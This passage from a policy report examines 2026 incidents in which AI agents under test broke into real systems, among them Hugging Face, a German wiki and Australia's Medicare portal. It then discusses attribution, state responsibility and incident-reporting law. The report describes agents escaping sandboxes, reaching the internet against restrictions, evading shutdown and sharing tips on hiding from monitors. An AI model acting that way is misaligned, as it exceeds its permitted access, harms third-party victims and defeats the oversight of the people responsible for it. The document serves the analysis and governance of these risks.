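Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic gave a similar account in July, calling its own incidents closer to operational failures and saying that Claude had apparently believed the real targets were part of a simulation. By September it instead attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation, but when Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved in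 almost the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The later explanation, recklessness, is better. A configuration error explains how agents got online in Irregular's tests, but not what they did there. It doesn't fit the other cases, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of their test environment and AISI's agents had permission to use the internet. Recklessness is also harder to fix than a configuration error. Anthropic looked for a root cause in its training and could not find a single one. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly saying that the setting was simulated, so 30% may overstate the danger.

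Most of these tests were unusual because developers had switched off safeguards that customers cannot switch off and had told the models to hack something. Anthropic's first search found only six offending runs among the 141,000 it checked, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

Critics answer that a company that keeps having accidents lacks adequate control. In an August letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards on testing and containment. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said OpenAI's terms had made a truly independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack impossible. The outside reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, had six days at OpenAI's offices, and their work mostly covered one week of events. David Krueger of the University of Montreal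 added that outside reviewers depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted records, so their findings deserve some trust, but they could not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings.

How people discovered the incidents gives the critics more support:

| Operator and target | Began | First noticed | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
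| Anthropic, several outside organisations | January, for the earliest | July and August | Anthropic, searching old records |
| Google, three companies | May | By late July | Irregular |
| OpenAI, German wiki | May 24 | June 2 | A volunteer moderator |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 16 | Hugging Face |
| AISI, an open-source project and other targets | July 25 | July 28 | AISI |
| Meta, one company | July or earlier | By late July | Irregular |

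Only AISI caught its agents during the activity, but it relied on general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the test. Irregular and Anthropic looked for such cases only after Hugging Face had made the risk obvious. There may well be other cases that nobody has looked for.

### What the operators changed

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all work on the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack. In August, after a two-week pause in some of its training, it announced stricter controls, including more use of AI models to monitor other models. The controls add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune (2026).

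The new controls did not prevent another escape. On September 20 OpenAI asked an agent in training to find obscure information without using the internet. The agent got around the restrictions, reached an outside chatbot and sent it 18 requests for help. An automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The agent did little damage, but the episode is probably the best evidence for the critics' view. It happened after OpenAI had spent two months on repairs, while the whole company was alert to the danger.

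OpenAI then extended the pause to all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools. The pause lasted until October 1. While making repairs, the company used its own agents to look for remaining weaknesses, and they found some in almost every service that still connected its training systems to the outside. METR and Redwood reported several more on October 23, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and says it will keep doing so until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

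A flat ban on internet access is easier to check than a promise of limited access. But OpenAI alone decides when to lift the ban, and it covers training, not customers' agents, which often need the internet to be useful.

Anthropic now requires contractors to meet certain conditions before they run its unreleased models without safeguards. It has also added monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and tests for the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another new monitor reviews records afterwards, but it would have missed the Mythos 5 case. METR is investigating all four incidents under an agreement that runs for at least eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. This partly answers Krueger, although Anthropic still grants the access. AISI will require a specific reason before it gives a test internet access, and will watch agents while they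 work.

### Private agents and foreign victims

No government intended any of these break-ins, and in most cases a private company, or a firm it had hired, was running the agents. The victims can be in another country, as with the German wiki and the Australian Medicare portal that OpenAI's agents also breached. Agents can also reach government systems. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, according to a New York Times report that Willison quotes. American officials could ask an American company what had happened, but they might have suspected a spy service if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company.

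A government may also know less than the company does. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement before anyone had identified the attacker, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's. If the victim had been a foreign ministry, American officials could have truthfully denied ordering the attack without knowing that it came from an American company. The ministry would have had little reason to believe them, since states also deny hacking they did order.

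## Working out who is responsible for an intrusion

The foreign ministry in that example could investigate for itself instead of trusting an American denial. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argues that hackers can't easily hide behind the internet's anonymity, contrary to common belief. It describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty. Investigators ask how the intruder got in, what sort of operation it was, and finally who ordered it and why. Technical evidence usually shows quite well how an intrusion was carried out, but it is a poor guide to the motive.

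### From traces to a name

Investigators start with what the intruder left behind, such as programs, records of commands and the addresses of the machines that sent them. Some of these traces reveal human habits. In 2014, when the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking, it pointed out that their control machines were inactive during lunchtime, nights and weekends in Shanghai. The Russian security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang in the code of an espionage program called Careto. A careful hacker can fake a working day or a few words of slang, so investigators look for several consistent clues.

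Investigators then compare the intrusion with earlier ones. Hackers reuse servers and code to save effort, which lets investigators connect separate attacks to one group. Researchers were reasonably sure that whoever wrote Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had also written a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared code that was not widely available.

Connecting a group to a government takes more work. In 2014 the security company CrowdStrike traced a hacker's online nickname to a man whose photo album showed military hats and a building in Shanghai. The building was the headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

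Spy agencies can add evidence that no company has. When intruders broke into the Pentagon and other American organizations in the late 1990s, investigators combined the technical records with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment, and eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

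Attribution is a judgement, which analysts express in phrases such as "high confidence". The American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent wrote that estimating "is what you do when you do not know". Analysts' expectations can distort their estimates. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran ordered it. An American analyst could make a similar mistake by assuming that Beijing directs every customer of the Chinese start-up that sold hacking software.

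Finally, officials decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on and whether to make it public. The more damage an intrusion does, the more a government will spend to find the culprit.

### What AI does to the evidence

AI may remove some of the clues that investigators use to identify attackers. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, argues that it strips out attackers' distinctive coding style, language and routines. The centre offers no measurements, but the argument is plausible. A model can write code in a standard style and add convincing Spanish slang on request, and the group GTG-1002 mostly used free tools that anyone could download. However, people still chose that group's targets and approved its break-ins. The choice of targets can reveal what an attacker wants, and the timing of approvals can show when its staff are awake.

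Investigators who rely on old rules of thumb may also misjudge intrusions by AI. Rid and Buchanan suggest that frequent mistakes point to amateurs, and that an attack using several zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't fixed) points to a state. OpenAI's agents showed signs of both. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, most of which failed. But they had first used a zero-day to reach the internet.

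The agents were also cautious. They issued every destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems with a setting that only simulates the result. Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity official, said that Stuxnet's precautions against collateral damage made it feel like the work of "a team of Washington lawyers". By the same reasoning, the intruder at Hugging Face could have been mistaken for a well-supervised spy service.

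The number of attackers is also harder to judge, because one person can control many agents. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) report in *When AI Agents Attack* that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They also warn that AI systems can generate false signals. Even a genuine trail may lead to a bystander. OpenAI's agents launched their main attack from a poorly secured system belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, so an investigator who traced the attack no further would have blamed the wrong party.

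AI also helps investigators. Hugging Face used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The company could then work out what the intruder had done, but not who was behind the intrusion.

### AI companies as accusers

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had suspected a leading AI developer because the attack was so sophisticated, but the confirmation came from OpenAI's own investigation, according to Cameron's *The five-day gap*. If OpenAI had not disclosed its findings, outsiders might have had only suspicions.

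An AI company can hold evidence about its customers that a victim never sees and a spy agency would normally have to steal. Anthropic, for example, could read the instructions that GTG-1002's operators gave to Claude. Such evidence weakens Rid and Buchanan's claim that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with much certainty. It doesn't overturn the claim, because an account's records show what somebody typed but not who employs them.

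Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in blaming China but did not publish its evidence. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing more detail makes an accusation more credible and lets other experts correct or strengthen it. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details, since hackers could use them to learn what it can detect, but outsiders have to trust a company that competes with Chinese developers. According to the University of Oxford, Florian Egloff, who studies public attribution, argues that accusations from states and security companies often lack transparency too, and that trust in them will require international mechanisms.

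A company's accusation can also become a dispute between governments. After Anthropic's announcement, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) advises governments to prepare for accusations by companies, which often track the same hackers and may publish first. Such an announcement could come during negotiations, or while an intelligence agency is still secretly watching the group.

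### An attack that nobody intended

Investigators now also have to consider that no human may have wanted the intrusion to happen. Programs have caused accidental damage since at least 1988, when Robert Morris released one meant to measure the size of the internet and a bug turned it into a highly disruptive worm. But Morris had at least decided to release his program, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target.

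The intruder's target may be the best clue to who is responsible. OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a published hacking test, which a criminal could hardly sell and a spy service would have little reason to want. But an agent seeking something more ordinary, such as login details or computing power, would look just like a criminal.

States could exploit this uncertainty. A government whose hackers got caught could admit that the attack came from its territory and blame a runaway agent. This would be harder to disprove than a flat denial, because the government would be accepting the technical evidence and disputing only the intention. The agent's original instructions could settle the matter, but the accused government would hold them and could withhold them or alter them before sharing them. The excuse might even be true. Just Security warns that a government could lose control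 of agents it had sent to attack real targets, and that this could escalate a conflict.

Intention is also a problem under national hacking laws. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that OpenAI would have been liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that American law treats an agent's break-in very differently. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and Cameron notes that it isn't obvious who that person would be. A victim could sue for negligence instead, but Delangue said Hugging Face would not take legal action, so no court will settle the question in that case.

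### When a company's act counts as a state's

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a Chinese power operator's network, though nobody told it to. It copies some internal files but does not interrupt the electricity supply. China wants to know whether the United States is responsible.

Lawyers would begin with the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely rely on them. They make a state responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to the state and breaks one of its international obligations. Four articles matter most for attribution here:

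| Article | The act counts as the state's if | The power operator case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A state organ, such as a ministry or an army, did it | No, unless a government body ran the test |
| 5 | The law gave the company governmental authority, which it was using at the time | Probably not, since companies test their own products as ordinary business |
| 8 | The company was acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Depends on what officials had asked for |
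| 11 | The state acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own | Only if Washington embraced the break-in afterwards |

On these facts the United States would probably not be responsible for the break-in itself. But if the NSA or CAISI had asked the company to measure the model's hacking ability, China's lawyers could invoke Article 8 and argue that the agent hacked on American instructions. American lawyers would answer that officials had asked for an attack on a simulated target. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the specific operation, and in 2007 it rejected a looser test for attributing acts to a state.

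The Commission's own commentary leaves more room for argument. When someone acting on a state's instructions goes too far, the state's responsibility depends on whether the extra conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. A break-in at a power company seems to go well beyond a laboratory test. But the officials would have requested a hacking test after several similar tests had reached real companies, so China could argue that the risk was part of their request.

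If CAISSI had run the agent itself, the United States would have a much weaker defence. Marques (2026) points out that a state is responsible for its own bodies even when they exceed their authority, and argues that it should be responsible for the reasonably foreseeable effects of AI it deploys, whatever it intended. Britain has already come close to this situation. AISI is part of a government ministry, so its agent's attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project would be fairly easy to attribute to the British state, though it is much less clear that the attempt broke any international obligation.

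The power operator case raises the same difficulty. France holds that another state's intrusion into French computer systems can violate French sovereignty. Britain does not accept a separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace. Copying files without cutting off the power could therefore be unlawful under the French view and lawful under the British one. Neither view would treat it as a use of force, which generally requires effects like those of a conventional attack.

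China might do better to argue that the United States failed to prevent the intrusion. In a 1949 case about mines in the Corfu Channel, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Lawyers call the duty to take reasonable care "due diligence". Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, which presents work by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, says the duty "arguably" covers harm from AI agents, including malfunctions that hurt private companies abroad. France and Japan, among others, accept that this duty is binding in cyberspace. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to support a general legal obligation.

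Even lawyers who accept the duty of due diligence would disagree about what the US government had to know. American officials may never have heard of this particular test, but after the incidents of 2026 they certainly know about the general danger. OpenAI has written that it expects AI-driven break-ins to become more common, and Cameron thinks this statement would make it easier to argue in a negligence claim that a future harm was foreseeable. China could make a similar argument about the American government. The United States could reply that due diligence requires reasonable efforts, not success, and that nobody has agreed on what counts as reasonable efforts to contain an AI agent.

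In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, and the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow them. One norm repeats the rule against knowingly letting others misuse a state's territory. Under another, states should respond to requests for help when malicious activity from their territory threatens another country's critical infrastructure, which would include the power operator. The norm against attacking such infrastructure fits less well, because it concerns intentional damage by states. The experts also said that accusations against states should be substantiated, and that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to blame its government.

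These norms would give China a reason to contact Washington before accusing it, and the reply would be useful evidence. Egloff and Smeets reproduce the researcher Jason Healey's ten-step scale of state responsibility, which runs from governments that help to stop an attack to governments that carry it out. If American officials tried to stop the agent and failed, the case would be near the innocent end of the scale. If they knew about the intrusion and did nothing, it would move to the level Healey calls "state-ignored", even though the agent's actions were the same.

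### Naming the culprit or staying silent

A government that knows who attacked it may still say nothing. An accusation can reveal how the government found out, and the hackers may then change their methods or avoid detection. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car near the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for hacking into its network. The Dutch could reveal this with little risk to their intelligence sources because they had seized the equipment. Egloff and Smeets point out that a similar announcement would have been much harder if the evidence had come from Dutch spies inside Russian computers. The Dutch government still waited until October, when it could coordinate its statement with Britain and other partners.

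Once a government publicly accuses a rival, voters and allies may expect it to retaliate, and the rival may treat the accusation itself as an escalation. A private complaint leaves both governments more options. In the power operator case, China could use the incident channel that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026 to ask for the agent's records before deciding whether to go public. An immediate public accusation would put pressure on Washington, but it might make the American company's lawyers less willing to share anything.

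Talks between rival states can be a reason to make a public accusation, or to withhold one because bad timing could wreck the negotiation. The United States unsealed its indictment of the five Chinese officers while officials were preparing for a summit between the two presidents. According to Egloff and Smeets, this gave the Americans leverage and made cybersecurity a priority for the leaders.

Governments also avoid complaining about conduct they engage in themselves. Most states spy, and allies hack one another too. *Striking the Right Balance* (Rupp, 2024) notes that states typically name their adversaries, and that Russia and China now make public accusations as well. Public accusations are therefore a poor guide to who is doing the hacking.

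But if the victim stays silent, other states may conclude that it accepts what happened, and winning support for sanctions is difficult without saying what they are for. Naming the intruder can also help defenders. Anne Neuberger, then a senior NSA official, said that network administrators fix a flaw faster when they learn that a foreign spy service is using it. Administrators do not have time to fix every flaw, so this information helps them decide which to fix first.

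The evidence that publicly naming hackers deters them is weak. A team at Columbia University examined nine hacking groups and concluded in 2020 that public disclosures had "unequivocally failed" to deter similar behaviour. The disclosures did cause the groups to pause. When the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese military group called APT1 in 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after the report. Nine groups are a small sample, and nobody can count the operations that governments cancelled for fear of exposure. Still, disrupting a group for a few months is unlikely to change a state's policy.

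Hackers may pause an operation after it is exposed, even if no government is accused. Kaspersky exposed two espionage campaigns in 2013 without naming a suspected country, and the hackers still withdrew. Publishing technical details forces hackers to replace their servers and tools. A government can therefore disrupt an operation without starting a diplomatic dispute by publishing the details but not naming the country it suspects, although it may still reveal what its spies can see.

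AI will probably shorten the pauses that follow when hackers are exposed. Egloff and Smeets note that exposure sets hackers back most when they have built their own expensive tools, and very little when they use tools that anyone can get. A group like GTG-1002, which used free software and a rented model, has little to rebuild. The group lost some accounts to Anthropic's bans, but it could open new ones under false names or switch to a model that it runs itself.

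## When governments and companies must report an incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody in the Australian government noticed until OpenAI sent an email in September. ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026) describes the break-in as the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. The government has since released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how news of the break-in passed from one office to the next.

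### The Medicare case

OpenAI was training an experimental model on research questions like those users might ask. One was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer and got into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a site where researchers look up aggregated figures. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and login credentials, and wrote files of its own, according to the company statement that Gibson (2026) quotes in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. It apparently saw no patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the site held only aggregated data, Cyprus Mail reported.

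The dates below come from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reviews the released documents.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| August 11 | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
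| September 11 | Security staff open the email |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

Albanese complained that 84 days had passed before OpenAI told his government about the breach. OpenAI did not know about it for the first 54 days, and told ABC News that it spent the next 30 "validating and investigating the facts".

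After that month of checking, the email was still inaccurate. It told Services Australia that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's statement in late September listed credentials among the things the model took. OpenAI also sent the email to an inbox that Services Australia checked only once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone read it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon conceded they should have gone directly to government officials.

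Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice of the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a machine-compiled digest of Australian press reports. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach at the time.

The government was slow too, taking nine days to get the news from a Services Australia inbox to the prime minister's office and five more to tell the public. The released messages show that staff worried OpenAI would disclose the breach before they were ready. Australian agencies also have a poor record of reporting their own data breaches. They took an average of 108 days to notify the privacy regulator, compared with three days for companies in 11 other industries, according to an analysis by the security firm Adaca, reported in Information Age's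 *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches*.

### Canberra's response

Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and set up a taskforce to review how Australia handles AI-related cyber incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate helped with a separate forensic investigation, and the government began moving the portal's data to a newer platform. Marles described the impact as "relatively minor". He also said OpenAI's dealings with three other Australian agencies appeared "entirely normal", Information Age reported. That seems too generous given OpenAI's later statement that its agents had found an exposed access key at one of the three, a Victorian health agency, and used it to query a reporting system. At another, the agents had tried and failed to get past access controls.

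OpenAI apologised on September 28. It promised its own Australian taskforce and money for cyber defence from a $1 billion fund, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. Kwon later said the company now reports data security incidents immediately.

The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the government said it would pursue criminal charges if it could. But the federal police told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had urged policymakers to consider enforcing existing laws against hacking before writing new ones. Enforcing those laws would be a useful test of the unsettled question of whose intention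 counts when an AI agent breaks in, but Australia has so far not done so.

On November 10 Albanese announced that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of the review, which it had not yet released. He said they included "mandatory AI company reporting" of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government also plans an AI safety regulator that can test models and impose penalties. The government's bill is due in parliament in 2027, and nobody has announced how long companies will have to report an incident. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, a summary of coverage in The Guardian, describes the recommendation more weakly, as advice to "consider" mandatory reporting.

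The review also proposed a new criminal offence for companies that develop a model that does harm and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that a person had wanted the break-in.

### Which rules would have required a report

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notification was at their own discretion. Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, has complained that AI companies often don't know how far existing rules cover them. But the national scheme for reporting data breaches concerns personal information, and the agent seems to have taken none.

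Other governments have written reporting rules aimed at AI developers. The table compares these with China's general rules for cyber incidents. For comparison, the last column assumes that each rule was in force and covered the Medicare breach.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Time limit | Latest date for Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date |
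| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it, to the AI Office | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | August 16 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | August 26 |
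| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers, to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | August 14 |
| China's incident reporting measures | Operators of the affected network, to their supervisors or the internet regulator | Incidents above a set size, such as a leak of a million people's personal data | 1 to 4 hours, depending on the operator | September 11, for Services Australia |

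It is doubtful that any of the rules setting fixed reporting deadlines for developers covered the breach. If they had, OpenAI's email of September 10 would have missed every deadline, by 15 to 27 days.

California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Medicare agent hurt nobody. The clause on deceiving the developer doesn't cover it either, because it got around the portal's defences, not OpenAI's controls. That clause comes closer to covering the agents on the German wiki, which shared tips on hiding from human monitors, but OpenAI could still argue that a cluttered programming site did not make a catastrophe more likely.

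The European code is the most likely to cover such a case, because it lists cyberattacks under serious cybersecurity breaches. But Albanese called the consequences minor, and the AI Act deals with risks inside the European Union. China's rules apply to networks in China, and the Medicare breach would have been too small for them anyway.

Most of these triggers require serious harm, probably because legislators wanted to spare regulators from many trivial reports. But how much harm an agent does after a break-in can depend on luck. The Medicare portal held only statistics, whereas an agent using the same methods on a site full of patient records could have exposed private medical information.

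### Why the victim comes last

None of the laws in the table clearly requires a developer to tell an organisation that its agent has broken into the organisation's systems. Older breach laws usually require the victim to report. China's measures do this, as does Australia's rule that organisations report ransomware payments within 72 hours, described in Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations*. This makes sense for ordinary crime, because the victim holds the damaged systems and attackers can't be expected to report themselves. It fails when an agent breaks in without orders, because the developer may be the only party that knows.

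The newer AI laws require developers to report incidents, but only to officials in their own country. California treats the reports as confidential and lets its agencies share them with the governor, the legislature, other state bodies and the federal government, but not with foreign governments. Even if OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to California on time, the Australian government might still not have heard about it.

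There was also no established way to report incidents through the US government. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI was still working in September on a way to report incidents to the government. American officials may therefore have had nothing to pass on.

Companies can fill part of this gap voluntarily. On September 16, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases of its models misbehaving. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. More complex cases, including those that may require telling an outside party, go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable, so the deadlines cover the incidents that matter least to outsiders. The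 six reports OpenAI published with the framework left out the Medicare breach. However, the framework governs publication and does not prevent OpenAI from phoning a victim on the first day.

As a country with no leading AI developer, Australia is approaching the problem from the victim's side. A duty to notify the Australian government would have covered the Medicare breach, provided that Australia could enforce it against a company in San Francisco. It would not help a hospital in a country with no such law. Rebecca Robertson, an executive quoted by Information Age, wants AI companies to notify the people affected directly instead of going through a regulator. This is the simplest remedy for an intrusion that nobody ordered, because a developer that has traced its agent to a system can usually work out who owns it. Sending a copy of the warning to the victim's government would still help,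 since a victim without a security team may not know what to do with it.

### Speed and delay

Early notice lets a victim fix a flaw before someone else exploits it. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. He gave no source for how this was measured, but if the true figure is a few weeks or less, OpenAI's 30 days were a serious risk. The flaw in the Medicare portal let an outsider run commands without an account or a password, and any criminal who found it during that month could have done the same.

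Public disclosure of one break-in can also help uncover others. If OpenAI had not disclosed the one at Hugging Face, Anthropic might never have searched its old test records and found incidents of its own.

The usual argument for waiting, that early reports are often wrong, is reasonable when a company is about to name a culprit or describe the damage publicly, since a false alarm about stolen medical records could frighten millions of people. It is a much weaker reason to delay a first, private warning to the victim. The European code allows for errors in early reports by calling for a short initial report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Under such a system, OpenAI could have written to Canberra in August that it suspected a breach and was still checking.

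Unfixed flaws give a company good reason to delay a public announcement, which could attract attackers, but also a reason to tell the victim sooner, since only the victim can fix its own website. The Australian government likewise delayed its public announcement, spending almost two weeks on repairs and investigation first.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a report on an unreleased model may reveal what the model can do, and an account of how the company detected the incident may reveal what its monitoring misses. Confidential reporting mostly solves this between a company and a friendly government. It would not reassure an American developer whose agent had broken into a Chinese ministry, because telling the Chinese government would reveal a new hacking ability to a rival state. US officials might well object too. A short warning that identifies the affected system but leaves out the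 model's methods may be the most anyone can expect in such a case.

Fear of liability probably keeps companies from reporting incidents more often than they admit. A company that reports a break-in by its AI agent comes close to admitting fault, so its lawyers will often advise it to wait. Victims should still be told, but lawmakers have to account for this reluctance. Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. It will need to, because its proposed offence of failing to prevent harm would otherwise make honest reporting legally riskier for companies than it is now.

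Even New York's strict 72-hour deadline would have cut the Australian delay only from 84 days to 57, because all the time limits start when somebody discovers an incident. A company that rarely checks its agents' records will also find little to report. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the security researcher Ax Sharma concludes that companies need to monitor their agents in real time. A duty to monitor would therefore do more than a shorter deadline, although regulators would find it harder to check.

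### The European Commission's investigations

The European Commission is the first regulator with strong powers to take up these incidents. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and restrict them or withdraw them from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

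Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, called a meeting of the Commission's scientific panel on October 9. The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by November 24. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones affected European companies, and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since.

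On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month or in January. The story, which Mint carried as *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude from this that the Commission has no power over what happens in a company's tests. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face.

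If the rules start to apply only when a model escapes, as the official holds, it is hard to blame the developer for poor precautions beforehand. The Commission would do better to rely on Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce risks from developing their models as well as from their use. The people who spoke to Bloomberg seem to have had this requirement in mind when they said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

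The Commission could also argue from the exclusion itself, which does not cover "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI can answer that it meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so they were not being tested in those conditions. That answer is weaker for the German wiki. The agents there seem to have been doing research on the live internet, and the victim was in the European Union. The wiki incident did little damage, but on this point of law it may give the Commission a better case than the far more serious attack on Hugging Face.

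The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so the companies could argue that it cannot punish earlier conduct, even though developers' duties under the Act had applied since August 2025. The September 20 escape at OpenAI came after the powers began, but it did little damage.

A fine would also cause political trouble, because President Trump has accused the European Union of using its technology laws to target American companies, and both developers are American. The Commission could weaken that accusation by focusing on European victims and asking Google and Meta the same questions, since their models also broke into companies during tests.

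## What states do with software flaws found by AI

OpenAI's agents used a zero-day to reach the internet before they attacked Hugging Face, so a close investigation of such a break-in may also reveal a flaw that nobody has fixed. A company would normally report the flaw to the software's maker. An agency like the NSA, which both spies and defends, may prefer to keep it secret and use it for spying. But the agency's own country usually runs the same software, and stays exposed for as long as the agency doesn't report the flaw.

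Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, defended keeping at least some flaws secret. *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017) quotes him arguing that the government may need them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked".

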